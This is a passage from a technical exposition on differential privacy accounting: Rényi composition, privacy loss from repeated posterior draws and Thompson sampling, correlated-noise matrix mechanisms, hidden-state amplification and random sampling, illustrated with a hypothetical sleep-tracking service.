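The transcript is everything the observer has seen so far, here the releases a₁, a₂ and so on. Each month's mechanism reads the private records and may also read the transcript. Suppose that, for every possible transcript a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, the mechanism of month t satisfies (α, τₜ)-RDP. The composition theorem, which Mironov proves, then bounds the divergence of the whole transcript at order α by

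τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τ_T.

It is enough to prove this for two months, since one can treat all earlier months as a single mechanism and add one month at a time. Let P and Q be the output probabilities on neighbouring datasets D and D′, with x for January's release and y for February's. The chain rule of probability gives P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x), and the same for Q. Therefore

E[ (P(x, y)/Q(x, y))^α ] = E[ (P(x)/Q(x))^α · E[ (P(y|x)/Q(y|x))^α | x ] ], with x and y drawn from Q.

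The inner average is taken over February's release, given January's. By assumption it is at most e^((α−1)τ₂) for every x, so this bound can move outside the outer average. The remaining average, over January's release, is at most e^((α−1)τ₁). Taking the logarithm of the product of the two bounds and dividing by α − 1 gives τ₁ + τ₂.

The proof does not require the releases to be independent, because the chain rule also holds for dependent outputs. Independence would not improve the result either. *Composition in Differential Privacy for General Granularity Notions (Long Version)* (2023) derives the same bound whether or not the mechanisms use each other's outputs.

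The proof requires February's bound to hold for every possible January output. Suppose the service normally publishes a posterior draw in February, but publishes the exact posterior mean whenever January's draw exceeds nine hours of sleep. Even if this happens only once in a million runs, the inner average is infinite in that case, which makes the total infinite at every order.

The service must also use fresh random numbers in February. If it reused January's, an observer who knew the records could work out the noise from January's release and predict February's release exactly. Given January's release, each possible February release would have a probability of zero or one, so the privacy loss would have no finite bound, even if February's release looked well protected by itself.

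The values τₜ are fixed numbers in this theorem. *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter* (Feldman and Zrnic, 2020) points out that the standard result therefore counts each round at its worst-case loss over all transcripts, and proves a separate theorem for losses that depend on earlier outputs. All the τₜ must also refer to the same order. The best order for converting the total to ε depends on the total itself, so an operator keeps a running sum at each of several orders and chooses among them only when reporting ε.

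The records may change between months, but Mironov notes that the Rényi bounds still add, whether the releases use the same version of the dataset or different ones, and whether or not anyone coordinates them. A service may also run several question-answering systems on the same records at once, so an observer can use one system's answer to choose a question for another. The simple proof doesn't cover this case because it applies only when each system finishes before the next begins. *Composition Theorems for Interactive Differential Privacy* (2022) proves that the bounds add in this case too.

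### Reusing a posterior and reusing a draw

Bayesian updating offers two ways to carry knowledge from March into April. In the first, the service keeps the March posterior private and uses it as the prior for April's records. By Bayes' rule, the result equals the posterior computed from all the records at once. April's release is therefore a fresh draw from a posterior that still depends on Ada's March record. The theorem applies because the stored posterior is a fixed function of the records and contains no random numbers from March. Ada incurs further privacy loss in April and in every later month.

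In the other, the service deletes March's records and centres April's prior on the draw it published in March. April's mechanism then reads only April's records and the transcript. Given the transcript, Ada's record has no influence on April's release, so her τ is zero from April on. Users who join in April need a bound that holds wherever the March draw fell. A normal model with known variance provides one, because its bound depends on the prior's width and not on its centre. With yes-or-no answers, the service would have to be more careful, because the orders available under a Beta prior depend on the prior's parameters, and a rule that set those parameters from past releases could make them too low.

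Answering more questions from a stored draw adds nothing to the total privacy loss, because of the post-processing property. Maciazek extends this to draws of whole functions, which no computer can store at every point. The service can evaluate the function where the first user asks, then sample its value at the next user's location from the posterior conditioned on the value already given. This second step reads the private data again but adds no privacy loss, because the answers have the same joint distribution as two readings from one complete draw, which the original bound covers. The service must store its earlier answers and condition on them, because sampling afresh for each question would make every answer a new release.

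### Ten years of monthly averages

The estimate of mean sleep shows how much depends on which records each update reads. Reports still range from 4 to 12 hours, but the model now takes their standard deviation σ to be 4 hours, so the range is 2σ long and k = 1. The prior is flat and so worth no records. One draw from a posterior based on n records then has a divergence of at most 2α/n, which is zCDP with ρ = 2/n. The values of ρ add across months, and Mironov's conversion, at its best order α = 1 + √(log(1/δ)/ρ), gives

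ε = ρ + 2√(ρ · log(1/δ)).

Suppose 1,000 new records arrive every month and the service keeps them all. The draw in month t uses 1,000t records and costs 0.002/t, so the total after T months is

ρ = 0.002 · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T).

The sum in brackets is 3.103 after 12 months and 5.369 after 120. The first row of the table gives the result at δ = 10⁻⁶. The second row applies if the service draws from the posterior of the same 1,000 records every month, and the third applies if each draw uses only that month's new records.

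| Records behind each monthly draw | ρ, 12 months | ε, 12 months | ρ, 120 months | ε, 120 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All so far, 1,000 new each month | 0.0062 | 0.59 | 0.0107 | 0.78 |
| The same 1,000 every month | 0.0240 | 1.18 | 0.2400 | 3.88 |
| Only the 1,000 new ones | 0.0020 | 0.33 | 0.0020 | 0.33 |

If the dataset stays fixed, Ada's record shifts the posterior mean by the same amount every month, and an observer can average the monthly draws. The average of twelve draws has one-twelfth the variance of a single draw, but Ada's record shifts it by just as much. In Maciazek's experiment with ten data points, an attacker who saw one draw did no better than chance at telling whether a particular point was in the dataset. With many draws, the attacker did almost as well as is possible with the exact posterior.

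When the dataset grows, Ada's influence shrinks faster than the noise, so each month adds less privacy loss than the last. The total loss is a harmonic series, which grows without limit, but so slowly that ε would take about 290 years to reach 1. With the fixed dataset, ε passes 1 in the ninth month.

These totals are for a record from the first month, which loses the most privacy. A record that arrives in month 61 joins 60,999 others and contributes to only sixty of the 120 draws, and its final ε is 0.28. If the service deletes every record after twelve months, ε stops growing at 0.59 for a first-month record and at 0.33 for a record that arrives after the first year.

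In the third row, each monthly draw is rough, but anyone can average the published draws without further privacy loss. After ten years, the average of 120 monthly draws has an error variance of 2σ²/120,000, exactly the same as that of a single draw from the posterior of all 120,000 records. Reading every record once therefore gives the same accuracy with less than half the ε. This works because the means of equal-sized groups average to the overall mean. Averaging does not generally work this way for a regression or a neural network.

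The assumed σ is also a large part of why the numbers in the table are small. With σ at one hour, as in the earlier calculation, k is 4 and every ρ is sixteen times larger. ε is then 3.25 after ten years of growing data and 18.4 after ten years of resampling the same 1,000 records.

### Thompson sampling

Some systems need a new posterior draw for every decision. One example is a system that uses Thompson sampling, a method for choosing repeatedly among options whose value is uncertain. Suppose the sleep service suggests one of five bedtime routines to each user who logs in, then records a score between 0 and 1 the next morning. For each routine, it draws a plausible mean score from the current posterior, and it suggests the routine with the highest draw. It usually suggests routines with good scores, but a routine with few scores has a wide posterior and sometimes gets the highest draw by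 chance, so the service keeps learning about it.

*Thompson Sampling Itself is Differentially Private* (Ou, Avella Medina and Cummings, 2024) analyses the method with normal priors and no added noise. The privacy guarantee covers a change to a single score, and the observer sees the sequence of suggestions but not the scores. If a routine has n scores, changing one of them moves its posterior mean by at most 1/(n + 1). The draw from that posterior has standard deviation 1/√(n + 1), so the mean moves by at most 1/√(n + 1) standard deviations. The suggestion is post-processing of the draws, so it adds no further privacy loss.

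The result uses Gaussian differential privacy (GDP). A mechanism is μ-GDP if telling two neighbouring datasets apart from its output is at least as hard as telling apart two normal variables with variance 1 and means 0 and μ. When mechanisms are composed, the squares of their μ's add. Once a routine has at least one score, each round is at worst 1/√2-GDP, so T rounds together are at worst √(T/2)-GDP. In Rényi terms, the privacy loss is at most ρ = 1/4 for each round and T/4 for T rounds.

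For T = 50, the result is 5-GDP, which gives ε = 35.6 at δ = 10⁻⁶. The paper's title is formally correct, but a guarantee that allows the observer's odds to shift by a factor of more than 10¹⁵ gives users no meaningful protection. Even two rounds give ε = 4.88.

This total assumes the routine never receives a second score. The privacy loss in a round is ρ = 1/(2(n + 1)), where n is the current count. If the service suggests Ada's routine in every round, the count rises each time and the losses form another harmonic series. They add up to 1.75 after 50 rounds, compared with 12.5 in the worst case, and to 3.24 after 1,000 rounds, compared with 250.

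Ada is worse off if she is the only person to have tried her routine, because its count stays at 1 and every further round adds another 1/4 to the total. Even if the service never suggests her routine, it reveals something about her score, because the service draws from its posterior each round and each failure to win is evidence that the score was low. Suppose the only rival is a well-tested routine with a mean of 0.75. Ada's routine wins any given round with probability 14% if she reported 0 and 36% if she reported 1. Each round it loses therefore adds 0.29 to the privacy loss. After five such rounds, the observed results are 4.3 times as likely if she reported 0 as if she reported 1.

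Long runs of this kind are improbable because the algorithm sooner or later tries the routine again, but the theorem must still cover them because it requires a bound for every possible history. Ou and colleagues therefore note that replacing 1/2 by 1/(n + 1) would not generally improve their guarantee, though accounting for the actual run might. That accounting would depend on n, which is visible in the transcript, so it needs the theorem for transcript-dependent privacy losses. Even then, the improvement for an unpopular option would be modest, because Thompson sampling tries an inferior option only about log T times in T rounds. The privacy loss for one of its scores therefore grows at least in proportion to T/log T, nearly as fast as T.

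*On The Differential Privacy of Thompson Sampling With Gaussian Prior* (Tossou and Dimitrakakis, 2018) had earlier given a much smaller ε, of order (log T)², with δ = T⁻⁴. Its proof sketch also starts from the shrinking influence of one score. The total is of that order if an option's count rises steadily, but the sketch doesn't cover an option whose count stays fixed, for which the sum is linear in T.

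Ou and colleagues offer two adjustments. The service can try every option b times before it starts to adapt, and it can multiply the variance of each draw by a factor c. The guarantee over T rounds becomes √(T/(c(b + 1)))-GDP, so keeping 100,000 rounds to 1-GDP requires c(b + 1) = 100,000. In simulations with five options, raising both b and c moderately lost less reward than raising either one alone. They also compared the adjusted method with two algorithms designed for privacy. One of these, Anytime-Lazy-UCB, did best at ε = 4.88. The adjusted method did much better than both as ε grew towards 35.6 and 96.7, but the guarantee offers very little protection at those values.

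### Choosing from a continuous range

If the service recommends a bedroom temperature instead of one of five routines, it can use a Gaussian process to model the score as an unknown function of temperature. Each round, it draws a function from the posterior and recommends the temperature where that function peaks. Maciazek gives the first privacy bound for this version of Thompson sampling, and the bound covers releasing the drawn functions as well as the recommendations.

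The result treats the recommended temperatures as public and the users' scores as private. Public inputs remove the leak through the posterior covariance, so only the leak through the mean remains. Scores must also stay within a fixed bound M in absolute value. For a kernel scaled to 1, the total after T rounds is then at most

ρ = 2M² / (r²(1 + r²)) · (1/σ₂² + 1/σ₃² + … + 1/σ_T²),

where σₜ is the scale of the draw in round t and r² is the noise-to-signal ratio, which stays fixed. The first round costs nothing because the service has no scores yet.

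If σₜ is constant, the total loss grows in proportion to T, as it does with five routines. When M, r and σ all equal 1, each round adds ρ = 1. This is four times the familiar 1/4 because scores between −1 and 1 have twice the range of scores between 0 and 1, and ρ grows with the square of the range.

The growth becomes slower because the standard version of the algorithm widens its draws over time. Its designers, Chowdhury and Gopalan, chose the schedule to limit lost reward, not for privacy. Under that schedule σₜ² rises at least as fast as t^(d/(2ν+d)) for the widely used Matérn kernels, where d is the number of input dimensions and ν describes how smooth the function is. The sum is then of order

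T^(2ν/(2ν+d)).

For one input and ν = 5/2, a common choice, the exponent is 5/6, so ten times as many rounds multiply the bound by about 6.8. For a rough function with ν = 1/2, the exponent is 1/2 and the factor is 3.2. The loss still grows without limit, and the reduction comes entirely from noisier draws. Maciazek also proves that adding further measurements never increases the influence of an existing score, but the bound uses the initial maximum of that influence, 1/(1 + r²), again because the algorithm may never return to that temperature.

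A service that personalises its advice may not meet the assumption that inputs are public. If the model also takes each user's age and medication as inputs, the covariance depends on private data and this bound no longer applies.

### Other ways to keep the account

An operator could also convert each month's release to an (ε, δ) guarantee and add the results. For 120 draws from the same 1,000 records, with a total δ of 10⁻⁶, this gives ε = 46.5, compared with 3.88 from the Rényi total. The advanced composition theorem, an older rule for (ε, δ) guarantees, gives 46.2 if the operator reserves half of δ for it. Both methods start from monthly ε values that each include an allowance for rare, large losses, whereas the Rényi account makes that allowance once, at the end.

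Adding worst cases overstates the loss for pure differential privacy too. Suppose Ada answers a yes-or-no question 250 times through randomised response, telling the truth with probability 51%. Each answer has ε = 0.04, and the simple sum is 10. The loss would reach 10 only if all 250 answers pointed the same way. Almost half point the wrong way and cancel most of the rest. The Rényi total accounts for this cancellation and gives ε = 3.5 at δ = 10⁻⁶. Mironov compared methods over up to 250 rounds of randomised response or Laplace noise and found that an analysis based on the mechanism's Rényi curve was tighter than any rule that used only its ε.

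Gaussian accounting applies in the monthly example because the total privacy loss under the worst replacement is exactly normal. The operator can therefore compute the smallest valid ε directly from μ = √(2ρ).

| Releases | Total ρ | ε from RDP | ε from Gaussian accounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months, growing data | 0.0062 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| 120 months, growing data | 0.0107 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| 12 months, same 1,000 records | 0.024 | 1.18 | 0.92 |
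| 120 months, same 1,000 records | 0.24 | 3.88 | 3.23 |
| Thompson sampling, 50 rounds | 12.5 | 38.8 | 35.6 |
| Thompson sampling, 200 rounds | 50 | 102.6 | 96.7 |

RDP overstates ε by about a third when the total is small and by only 6% when it is large, so the relative error is largest where the guarantee is strong enough to be useful. All the excess comes from converting the total Rényi divergence to ε, because the divergences of these normal draws add exactly. The tighter conversion of Canonne and colleagues lowers ε from 3.88 to 3.46, which removes about two thirds of the excess.

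Ou and colleagues compared three ways to total the privacy loss over 1,000 rounds of Thompson sampling. The Gaussian and Rényi totals were close, with the Gaussian slightly lower when δ was small, and both were far below the total from advanced composition. For advanced composition, they analysed the published choice directly instead of assuming that the observer sees every draw. This should lower the total, because a choice reveals less than the draws behind it, but the weaker composition rule more than cancelled the gain.

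Gaussian accounting requires a Gaussian bound for each round, and a Rényi total cannot be converted into one. Zhou and Liu list a conversion from ρ-zCDP to √(2ρ)-GDP, but it fails for Ada's randomised answer with a 3/4 chance of truth. That mechanism satisfies zCDP with ρ = 0.549, so the conversion would make it 1.05-GDP. An observer with a 25% false-alarm rate would have to miss at least 35% of cases. But an observer who believes the answer has a 25% false-alarm rate and misses only 25% of cases. The reverse conversion, from μ-GDP to zCDP with ρ = μ²/2, is valid.

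Numerical accountants can also handle privacy losses that aren't normally distributed. They store the distribution of each round's loss on a fine grid. Because losses add from round to round, the program combines the distributions by convolution and computes ε from the tail of the result. The precision is limited only by the grid, and for the monthly example the answer would match the Gaussian column. The method needs more information than RDP does. Each round requires a pair of distributions that are at least as easy to tell apart as the outputs on any two neighbouring datasets, whatever happened in earlier rounds. This pair is well known for Gaussian noise, but a new kind of posterior needs its own proof. RDP accounting needs only one number per order for each mechanism, so it can combine a noisy count, a posterior draw and a training run without using the full distributions of their losses.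 Murtagh and Vadhan proved that optimally combining mechanisms described by different (ε, δ) pairs is computationally intractable.

RDP also cannot handle a release that has any chance, however small, of exposing a record outright. One such release makes the total infinite, whereas a numerical accountant adds the probability of exposure to δ. Approximate samplers can cause the same problem because they may have no finite Rényi bound. The operator can still add up the losses for exact draws, convert the total to ε and then allow for the sampler's error. If every monthly draw is within 10⁻⁹ of the exact posterior, for any dataset and any history, the errors over 120 months add up to at most 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. By the formula of Bertazzi and colleagues, the ten-year total then stays at ε = 0.78, and δ rises from 10⁻⁶ to about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶.

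## Updates that share noise or carry hidden state forward

A service that retrains every month usually continues from last month's weights, or from the point where its sampler stopped, so May's version depends on April's. The composition theorem still allows the monthly bounds to be added, but it requires fresh randomness each month and a bound that holds whatever came before. Whether an update meets those conditions depends on what it inherits from earlier months and whether the observer has seen that inherited state.

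### Starting from published weights

Suppose the service trains April's published model further on May's records with DP-SGD. DP-SGD limits how far one record can shift a step, even though the starting weights affect every gradient. May's privacy bound therefore holds for every possible April model, and ordinary composition applies.

If the service starts May's Markov chain from April's published draw and stops early, May's draw will stay close to April's. The service can count May's draw as a fresh posterior draw only if it has proof that the chain converges from every starting point. Otherwise it must account for the privacy loss from the sampler's own steps.

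Training software also keeps state that it never publishes, such as momentum, a running average of past gradients. Momentum computed from noisy gradients is post-processing and adds no privacy loss if the accounting already treats those gradients as released. But if the software averages the raw gradients, April's records influence May's update through the momentum, and the monthly bounds omit that influence.

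### A running sum of eight updates

Some algorithms deliberately make the noise in one update depend on earlier noise. In gradient descent, the current weights equal the starting weights minus a multiple of the sum of all gradients so far, so accuracy depends more on the error in that sum than on the error in any single gradient.

Suppose a service publishes a running sum after each of eight updates, and Ada's record can change one update by at most 1. Henzinger and Safavi describe three ways to add noise in *Securing Dynamic Data*. The simplest adds fresh noise to every published sum. If Ada's record is in the first update, it affects all eight sums, so each needs a lot of noise. The second method adds noise to each update and sums the noisy updates, so the noise builds up.

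The third, tree aggregation, adds noise to single updates and to blocks of two, four and eight, then builds each sum from as few blocks as possible. For example, the seventh sum combines the block of updates 1–4, the block of updates 5–6, and update 7. Ada's record falls into at most four blocks.

*Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) analyses another simple scheme, which subtracts a fraction λ of the previous update's noise from the current one. The table gives the noise variance in each published sum, with Gaussian noise throughout and λ = 0.7. All four methods give the whole sequence the same guarantee, zCDP with ρ = 1/2, or ε = 4.88 at δ = 10⁻⁶.

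| Running sum after update | Noise on each sum | Noise on each update | Tree | Cancelling 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 4 | 1.95 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 8 | 2.31 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 2.48 |
| 5 | 8 | 5 | 8 | 2.66 |
| 6 | 8 | 6 | 8 | 2.83 |
| 7 | 8 | 7 | 12 | 3.01 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 3.19 |

With only eight updates, the tree is worse than independent noise on each update for six of the sums and better only for the last. It does better in longer runs because the number of blocks grows with the logarithm of the number of updates. From 21 updates on, its worst error is lower than that of independent noise. Over 120 monthly updates, its variance never exceeds 42, while the variance with independent noise reaches 120.

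Cancellation helps even in a short run, but an observer can exploit it. Anyone who guesses Ada's value can work out the noise in the first update and check the guess against the second, where 70% of that noise returns with the opposite sign. Her record therefore counts at full strength in the first update, 0.7 in the second, 0.49 in the third and so on. The squares of these numbers add up to 1.95, so the underlying noise needs a variance of 1.95 instead of 1. Pillutla and colleagues numerically computed the best possible pattern of correlations for eight updates, which brings the worst variance down to 2.28.

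### Accounting for the whole sequence at once

When releases share noise, adding their separate bounds can understate or overstate the total privacy loss. If Ada's record arrives in the seventh update of the tree, it affects the seventh and eighth sums, which have variances 12 and 4. Their separate bounds add up to ρ = 1/24 + 1/8 = 0.17. But an observer can subtract the sixth sum from the seventh, which removes the noise they share and leaves update 7 with a variance of 4. The true total is therefore 1/8 + 1/8 = 0.25. For a record in the first update, adding the bounds overstates the loss, giving 0.73 instead of 0.50.

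The solution is to treat all the updates as one mechanism. Let G be the table of gradients, one row per update, and let A be the matrix that turns it into running sums. A matrix-factorisation mechanism writes A as a product BC and releases

B(CG + Z) = AG + BZ,

where Z is fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Multiplying by B is post-processing, so only CG + Z matters for privacy, and that is ordinary Gaussian noise added to one large table of numbers. If each record enters one update and changes it by at most 1, the Rényi bound for the entire sequence is

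τ(α) = αc²/(2σ²),

where c is the length of the longest column of C.

In the tree, the entries of C are zeros and ones that show which updates belong to which block. This gives a bound in which c² is log₂(n + 1), rounded up, for n updates. Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues proved this bound for DP-FTRL, a training algorithm based on tree noise, in *Practical and Private (Deep) Learning without Sampling or Shuffling* (2021). The bound holds for any order of the records and does not require a convex loss. According to *Unified Privacy Guarantees for Decentralized Learning via Matrix Factorization* (2025), Denisov and colleagues later formalised the general matrix version. The proof also covers gradients computed at earlier noisy models, though this relies on the noise being Gaussian. The next section discusses records that respond to earlier releases.

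When a record contributes to more than one update, its total privacy loss is greater than the sum of the losses from each contribution. If Ada's data enter the first two updates of the tree, the block totals that cover both updates include her data twice. Adding the losses from the two contributions gives ρ = 0.88, but the correct value is 1.63. Kairouz and colleagues made this mistake in the original conference version of their paper and later corrected it. After the correction, DP-FTRL needed a larger ε to overtake DP-SGD in runs with many passes over the data.

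One remedy is to start a new tree for each pass, so that the totals for the passes add as usual. Another is to require a gap of at least b updates between contributions from the same person. If the columns of C spread each contribution over at most b consecutive rows, that person's contributions do not overlap and their bounds add.

Correlated noise could make the ten-year average of sleep much more accurate. In the earlier scheme, where each monthly draw uses 1,000 new records, the average of 120 draws has twice the error variance of the exact average. Suppose the service stops publishing posterior draws and instead publishes monthly averages with correlated noise, at the same total of ρ = 0.002. Based on figures from Pillutla and colleagues, the best correlation pattern for 128 updates keeps the noise variance of the running total below 5.4 times that of one month's independent noise, compared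 with 120 times without correlation. The ten-year average would then have only about 4.5% more error variance than the exact average.

There is no such gain if every update uses every record. Pillutla and colleagues prove that in that case, independent noise achieves the smallest possible worst-case error in the running sum.

### Correlated noise in large models

The privacy bound does not depend on the number of weights, so it applies unchanged to large models, where the main obstacle is memory. *DP-λCGD* (2026) notes that earlier work on training with several passes had to store one noise vector per step. For a model with 7 billion weights at four bytes each, one vector takes 28 gigabytes, so 2,000 steps would require 56 terabytes.

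The tree needs at most about 13 vectors at that length. Pillutla and colleagues also describe BLT, a mechanism that summarises past noise in a few buffers. With four buffers and 2,048 updates, its worst standard deviation is 3.49 times that of the independent noise needed for a single update. The ratio is 3.18 for the best known pattern and 45.3 for independent noise on each update. *DP-λCGD* proposes a method that uses essentially the same memory as DP-SGD.

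Much of the evidence on accuracy comes from small models. Pillutla and colleagues reproduce an image-classification test on a network with about half a million weights. At ε of 3 and above, correlated noise without random sampling of the records gave higher accuracy than independent noise with sampling. At lower ε, independent noise with sampling was more accurate. Correlated noise with sampling was more accurate than independent noise at every ε tested.

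### Keeping the intermediate models secret

Composition charges for every step of training as if the observer had seen its result. If the service publishes only the final model, later noise helps to hide the effect of earlier records. Feldman, Mironov and colleagues (2018), in *Privacy Amplification by Iteration*, proved this for contractive steps, which never move two models further apart. Let two training runs start a distance d apart, and let each apply T such steps and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ after every one. The divergence between their final models is then at most

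αd²/(2Tσ²).

This is the divergence the runs would have if the noise from all T steps added up. A gradient step is contractive if the step is not too large and the loss is smooth and convex, meaning roughly that it has no abrupt bends and only one valley. If the algorithm processes n records one at a time, the first record's bound is 1/n of the last one's, because n rounds of noise cover the first record and only one is certain to cover the last. These bounds hold even if the order of the records is public.

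In the running sum with independent noise, publishing only the eighth total gives every record the same loss, ρ = 1/16. The general theorem bounds the loss at 1/16 for the first record but at 1/2 for the last, because it also covers contractive steps that could shrink the earlier noise before the last record arrives.

The loss can also stop growing when every step reads the same records. Suppose the service estimates average sleep from a known starting value. Each step moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards the average of the records and adds Gaussian noise. Let ρ₁ be the privacy loss from publishing the result of one step. Because everything is normal, one can calculate the loss from the final estimate exactly. After K steps it is

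19ρ₁ · (1 − 0.9^K)/(1 + 0.9^K).

| Steps | Loss if every step is public | Loss if only the last is public |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ρ₁ | ρ₁ |
| 10 | 10ρ₁ | 9.2ρ₁ |
| 100 | 100ρ₁ | 19ρ₁ |
| 1,000 | 1,000ρ₁ | 19ρ₁ |

Each step pulls the estimate towards an average that includes Ada's record, but it also shrinks the effect of all earlier pulls by a tenth. After enough steps, the record's total effect on the estimate levels off.

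Chourasia, Ye and Shokri (2021), in *Differential Privacy Dynamics of Langevin Diffusion and Noisy Gradient Descent*, proved that the Rényi bound levels off in this way for any smooth and strongly convex loss, one that curves upwards at least as steeply as some fixed parabola. For n records and K steps of size η, their bound is proportional to

α/(σ²n²) · (1 − e^(−ηK/2)).

Altschuler and Talwar (2022), in *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent*, replaced the assumption of strong convexity with ordinary convexity and a limit on the range of the weights. That limit keeps any two runs within a fixed distance of each other, however long they last. The theorem of Feldman and colleagues then shows that the noise from the most recent steps hides any difference that built up earlier. After a short initial period, further training does not increase the bound on privacy loss.

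Neural networks do not have convex losses. *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness* (Chien and Li, 2024) proves a bound that levels off without convexity, but it still requires a limited range for the weights and a condition on how abruptly gradients can change. *It's Our Loss* (2024) shows that some restriction is unavoidable by constructing a non-convex loss for which the final model leaks as much as the full sequence of intermediate models. To apply a hidden-state bound to a large network, an operator therefore has to prove that the network's loss meets the conditions and that the resulting constants are small enough to make the bound tighter than composition. Without such a proof, the safe choice is to count the privacy loss of every step.

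A hidden-state bound also covers only the steps between published versions, so a service that publishes several versions must add the bounds for each interval. Suppose it takes 100 steps a month, for a year, on the same records. If it publishes only December's estimate, the total privacy loss is 19ρ₁. If it publishes every month, each month starts from a value the observer knows and adds another 19ρ₁, for a total of 228ρ₁ over the year. Publishing every step would bring the total to 1,200ρ₁.

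Later training cannot reduce privacy loss that has already happened. If the service used Ada's record only in March and then published that month's model, the noise it adds in April does nothing to hide her from someone who kept a copy. Feldman and colleagues note that their assumption also rules out sharing intermediate updates, a standard step in federated learning, where many devices train one model without pooling their data.

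### Choosing records at random

Another way to lower the cost of a step is to hide who took part in it. Under Poisson sampling, each record joins each step independently with probability p. If a step would be (ε, δ)-differentially private for the records it reads, sampling improves this to

ε′ = log(1 + p(e^ε − 1)), δ′ = pδ.

With p = 0.001, an ε of 1 falls to 0.0017, but an ε of 10 falls only to 3.1. For Gaussian noise at moderate orders, the Rényi bound shrinks roughly in proportion to p².

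The selection of records must be random and hidden from the observer. A service that trains on each week's new records meets neither condition, because anyone who knows when Ada joined knows which update used her record. A service that stores its records and samples from the whole archive can meet both. Pillutla and colleagues point out that sampling this way loses the time order a model needs to follow changing behaviour. In federated learning, the operator may be unable to sample uniformly, since phones are available only when idle, charging and connected to Wi-Fi.

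Even in an ordinary data centre, training software usually shuffles the records and processes them in fixed-size batches. Researchers have often reported the privacy guarantee for Poisson sampling anyway. Pillutla and colleagues consider this unacceptable in real applications because shuffling can give weaker privacy.

Random allocation, which uses each person's data in exactly k of t steps chosen at random, is closer to how such systems run. Suppose Ada's record enters one of eight updates and the noise has standard deviation 1. With her record, the output distribution is an average over eight possibilities, so the likelihood ratio is the average of the eight ratios for the separate updates. At order 2, the divergence of the outputs with her record from those without it is 0.195. Poisson sampling with p = 1/8 gives 0.212, and if an observer knows which update used her record, the divergence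 is 1. The lower divergence under allocation than under Poisson sampling agrees with *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT* (2026), which reports that for Gaussian noise, allocation is slightly more private than Poisson sampling in nearly all settings.

The divergence still depends on when a user arrives. If Ada joins when only two updates remain, allocation can hide her participation only between those two, and the divergence rises to 0.62.

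Real batches also have size limits, and an observer may see how many records each contains. *Counting on Dummies* (2026) extends the analysis to visible counts and truncated batches. Apart from lower-order terms, the privacy loss is at most that of Poisson sampling at a rate of about k/t, applied to a step that also reveals its count. These results don't require a convex loss function, so they apply to large networks if each step has a valid bound.

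Combining random selection with correlated noise is harder, because the usual analysis composes steps whose noise is independent. Pillutla and colleagues describe a solution for mechanisms that spread each record over at most b updates. The service divides its records into b groups and samples from one group at a time, in rotation. With b = 4, a run of 1,000 updates has the same guarantee as 250 steps of DP-SGD at four times the sampling probability, with the noise scaled to the longest column of C.

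An earlier accounting method for random allocation estimated the privacy loss by simulation. The number of samples it needed was inversely proportional to δ, so reducing δ from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹ would take a thousand times as many. *Sampling-Free Privacy Accounting for Matrix Mechanisms under Random Allocation* (2026) presents a method that doesn't need simulation.

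## Data that depend on what the model released earlier

One user's record can change the data that other users of the sleep service supply later, because they act on its advice. Suppose the March version recommends an earlier bedtime. Thousands of people try it and record how they slept, and the service retrains on those records in April. Without Ada's record, the March draw might have come out slightly differently, which would have changed the advice and many of April's records.

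Neighbouring datasets differ in one record, but here most of April's dataset changes. The accounting usually doesn't have to include the changes in other users' records, because those users react to a model that the observer has already seen. If it did include them, the bound could become very large. With Gaussian noise, changing k records can move a mean k times as far and so multiply ρ by k², which is a factor of a million for 1,000 records. Leaving these changes out is valid only under certain conditions, and some mechanisms that look very private don't meet them.

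### Streams fixed in advance

In continual observation, records arrive one at a time and the mechanism releases an output after each. The original definition, from around 2010, compares two streams of T records that are equal except at one position. The usual (ε, δ) inequality must hold for every such pair and every set of complete output sequences. A Rényi version instead bounds the Rényi divergence between the two distributions of output sequences. Researchers call these streams oblivious because every record is fixed before the first release and so cannot depend on any output.

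Feedback and ordinary training both break this assumption. Bun, Gaboardi and Wagaman (2026) note in *Separating Oblivious and Adaptive Differential Privacy under Continual Observation* that gradient descent needs protection against adaptive inputs even when the dataset never changes. Each gradient depends on the current model, which depends on the noisy gradients released before it.

### A game with one hidden bit

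*The Price of Differential Privacy under Continual Observation* (Jain, Raskhodnikova and colleagues, 2021) defines privacy for data streams in which later records can depend on earlier outputs. The definition is a game between the mechanism and an adversary. In each round, the adversary submits a record and sees the mechanism's output before writing the next record. In one round of its choice, the adversary submits two records, for example Ada's real record and a blank one. A hidden bit, unknown to both players, determines which of the two the mechanism receives.

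The adversary's view consists of its own random choices and every message between the players. The mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private against adaptive streams if, for every adversary, the views under "left" and "right" satisfy the usual inequality in both directions. It satisfies ρ-zCDP if the Rényi divergence between the views is at most ρα at every order α. Restricting the definition to adversaries that choose all the records in advance gives the oblivious definition.

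Jain and colleagues treat the attacker and the process that generates the data as a single adversary. No real attacker writes every user's sleep diary, but combining the two lets the definition allow any relationship between them. A guarantee against every adversary then covers every way users might react, including ways nobody has modelled. It also covers an attacker who opens fake accounts and writes some of the records. The adversary can choose the challenge round after seeing earlier outputs, so the guarantee covers someone who joins the service because of the March model's output.

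### When the bounds still add

The proof of composition from the monthly releases carries over to this game. Once the adversary's random choices are fixed, the transcript up to round t determines every record the adversary has written, so the "left" and "right" datasets differ only in the challenge record. If the mechanism in round t has a Rényi divergence of at most τₜ for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every earlier transcript, the inner average in the chain-rule proof is still at most e^((α−1)τₜ), and the whole view has a divergence of at most τ₁ + … + τ_T.

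April's changed records add nothing to this total because the users' reactions depend only on published outputs. Chan, Shi and colleagues (2026) state in *Continual Learning With Participation Privacy* that the two streams that actually occur need not remain neighbours once the models diverge. The proof compares two worlds that have produced the same outputs so far, not those two streams.

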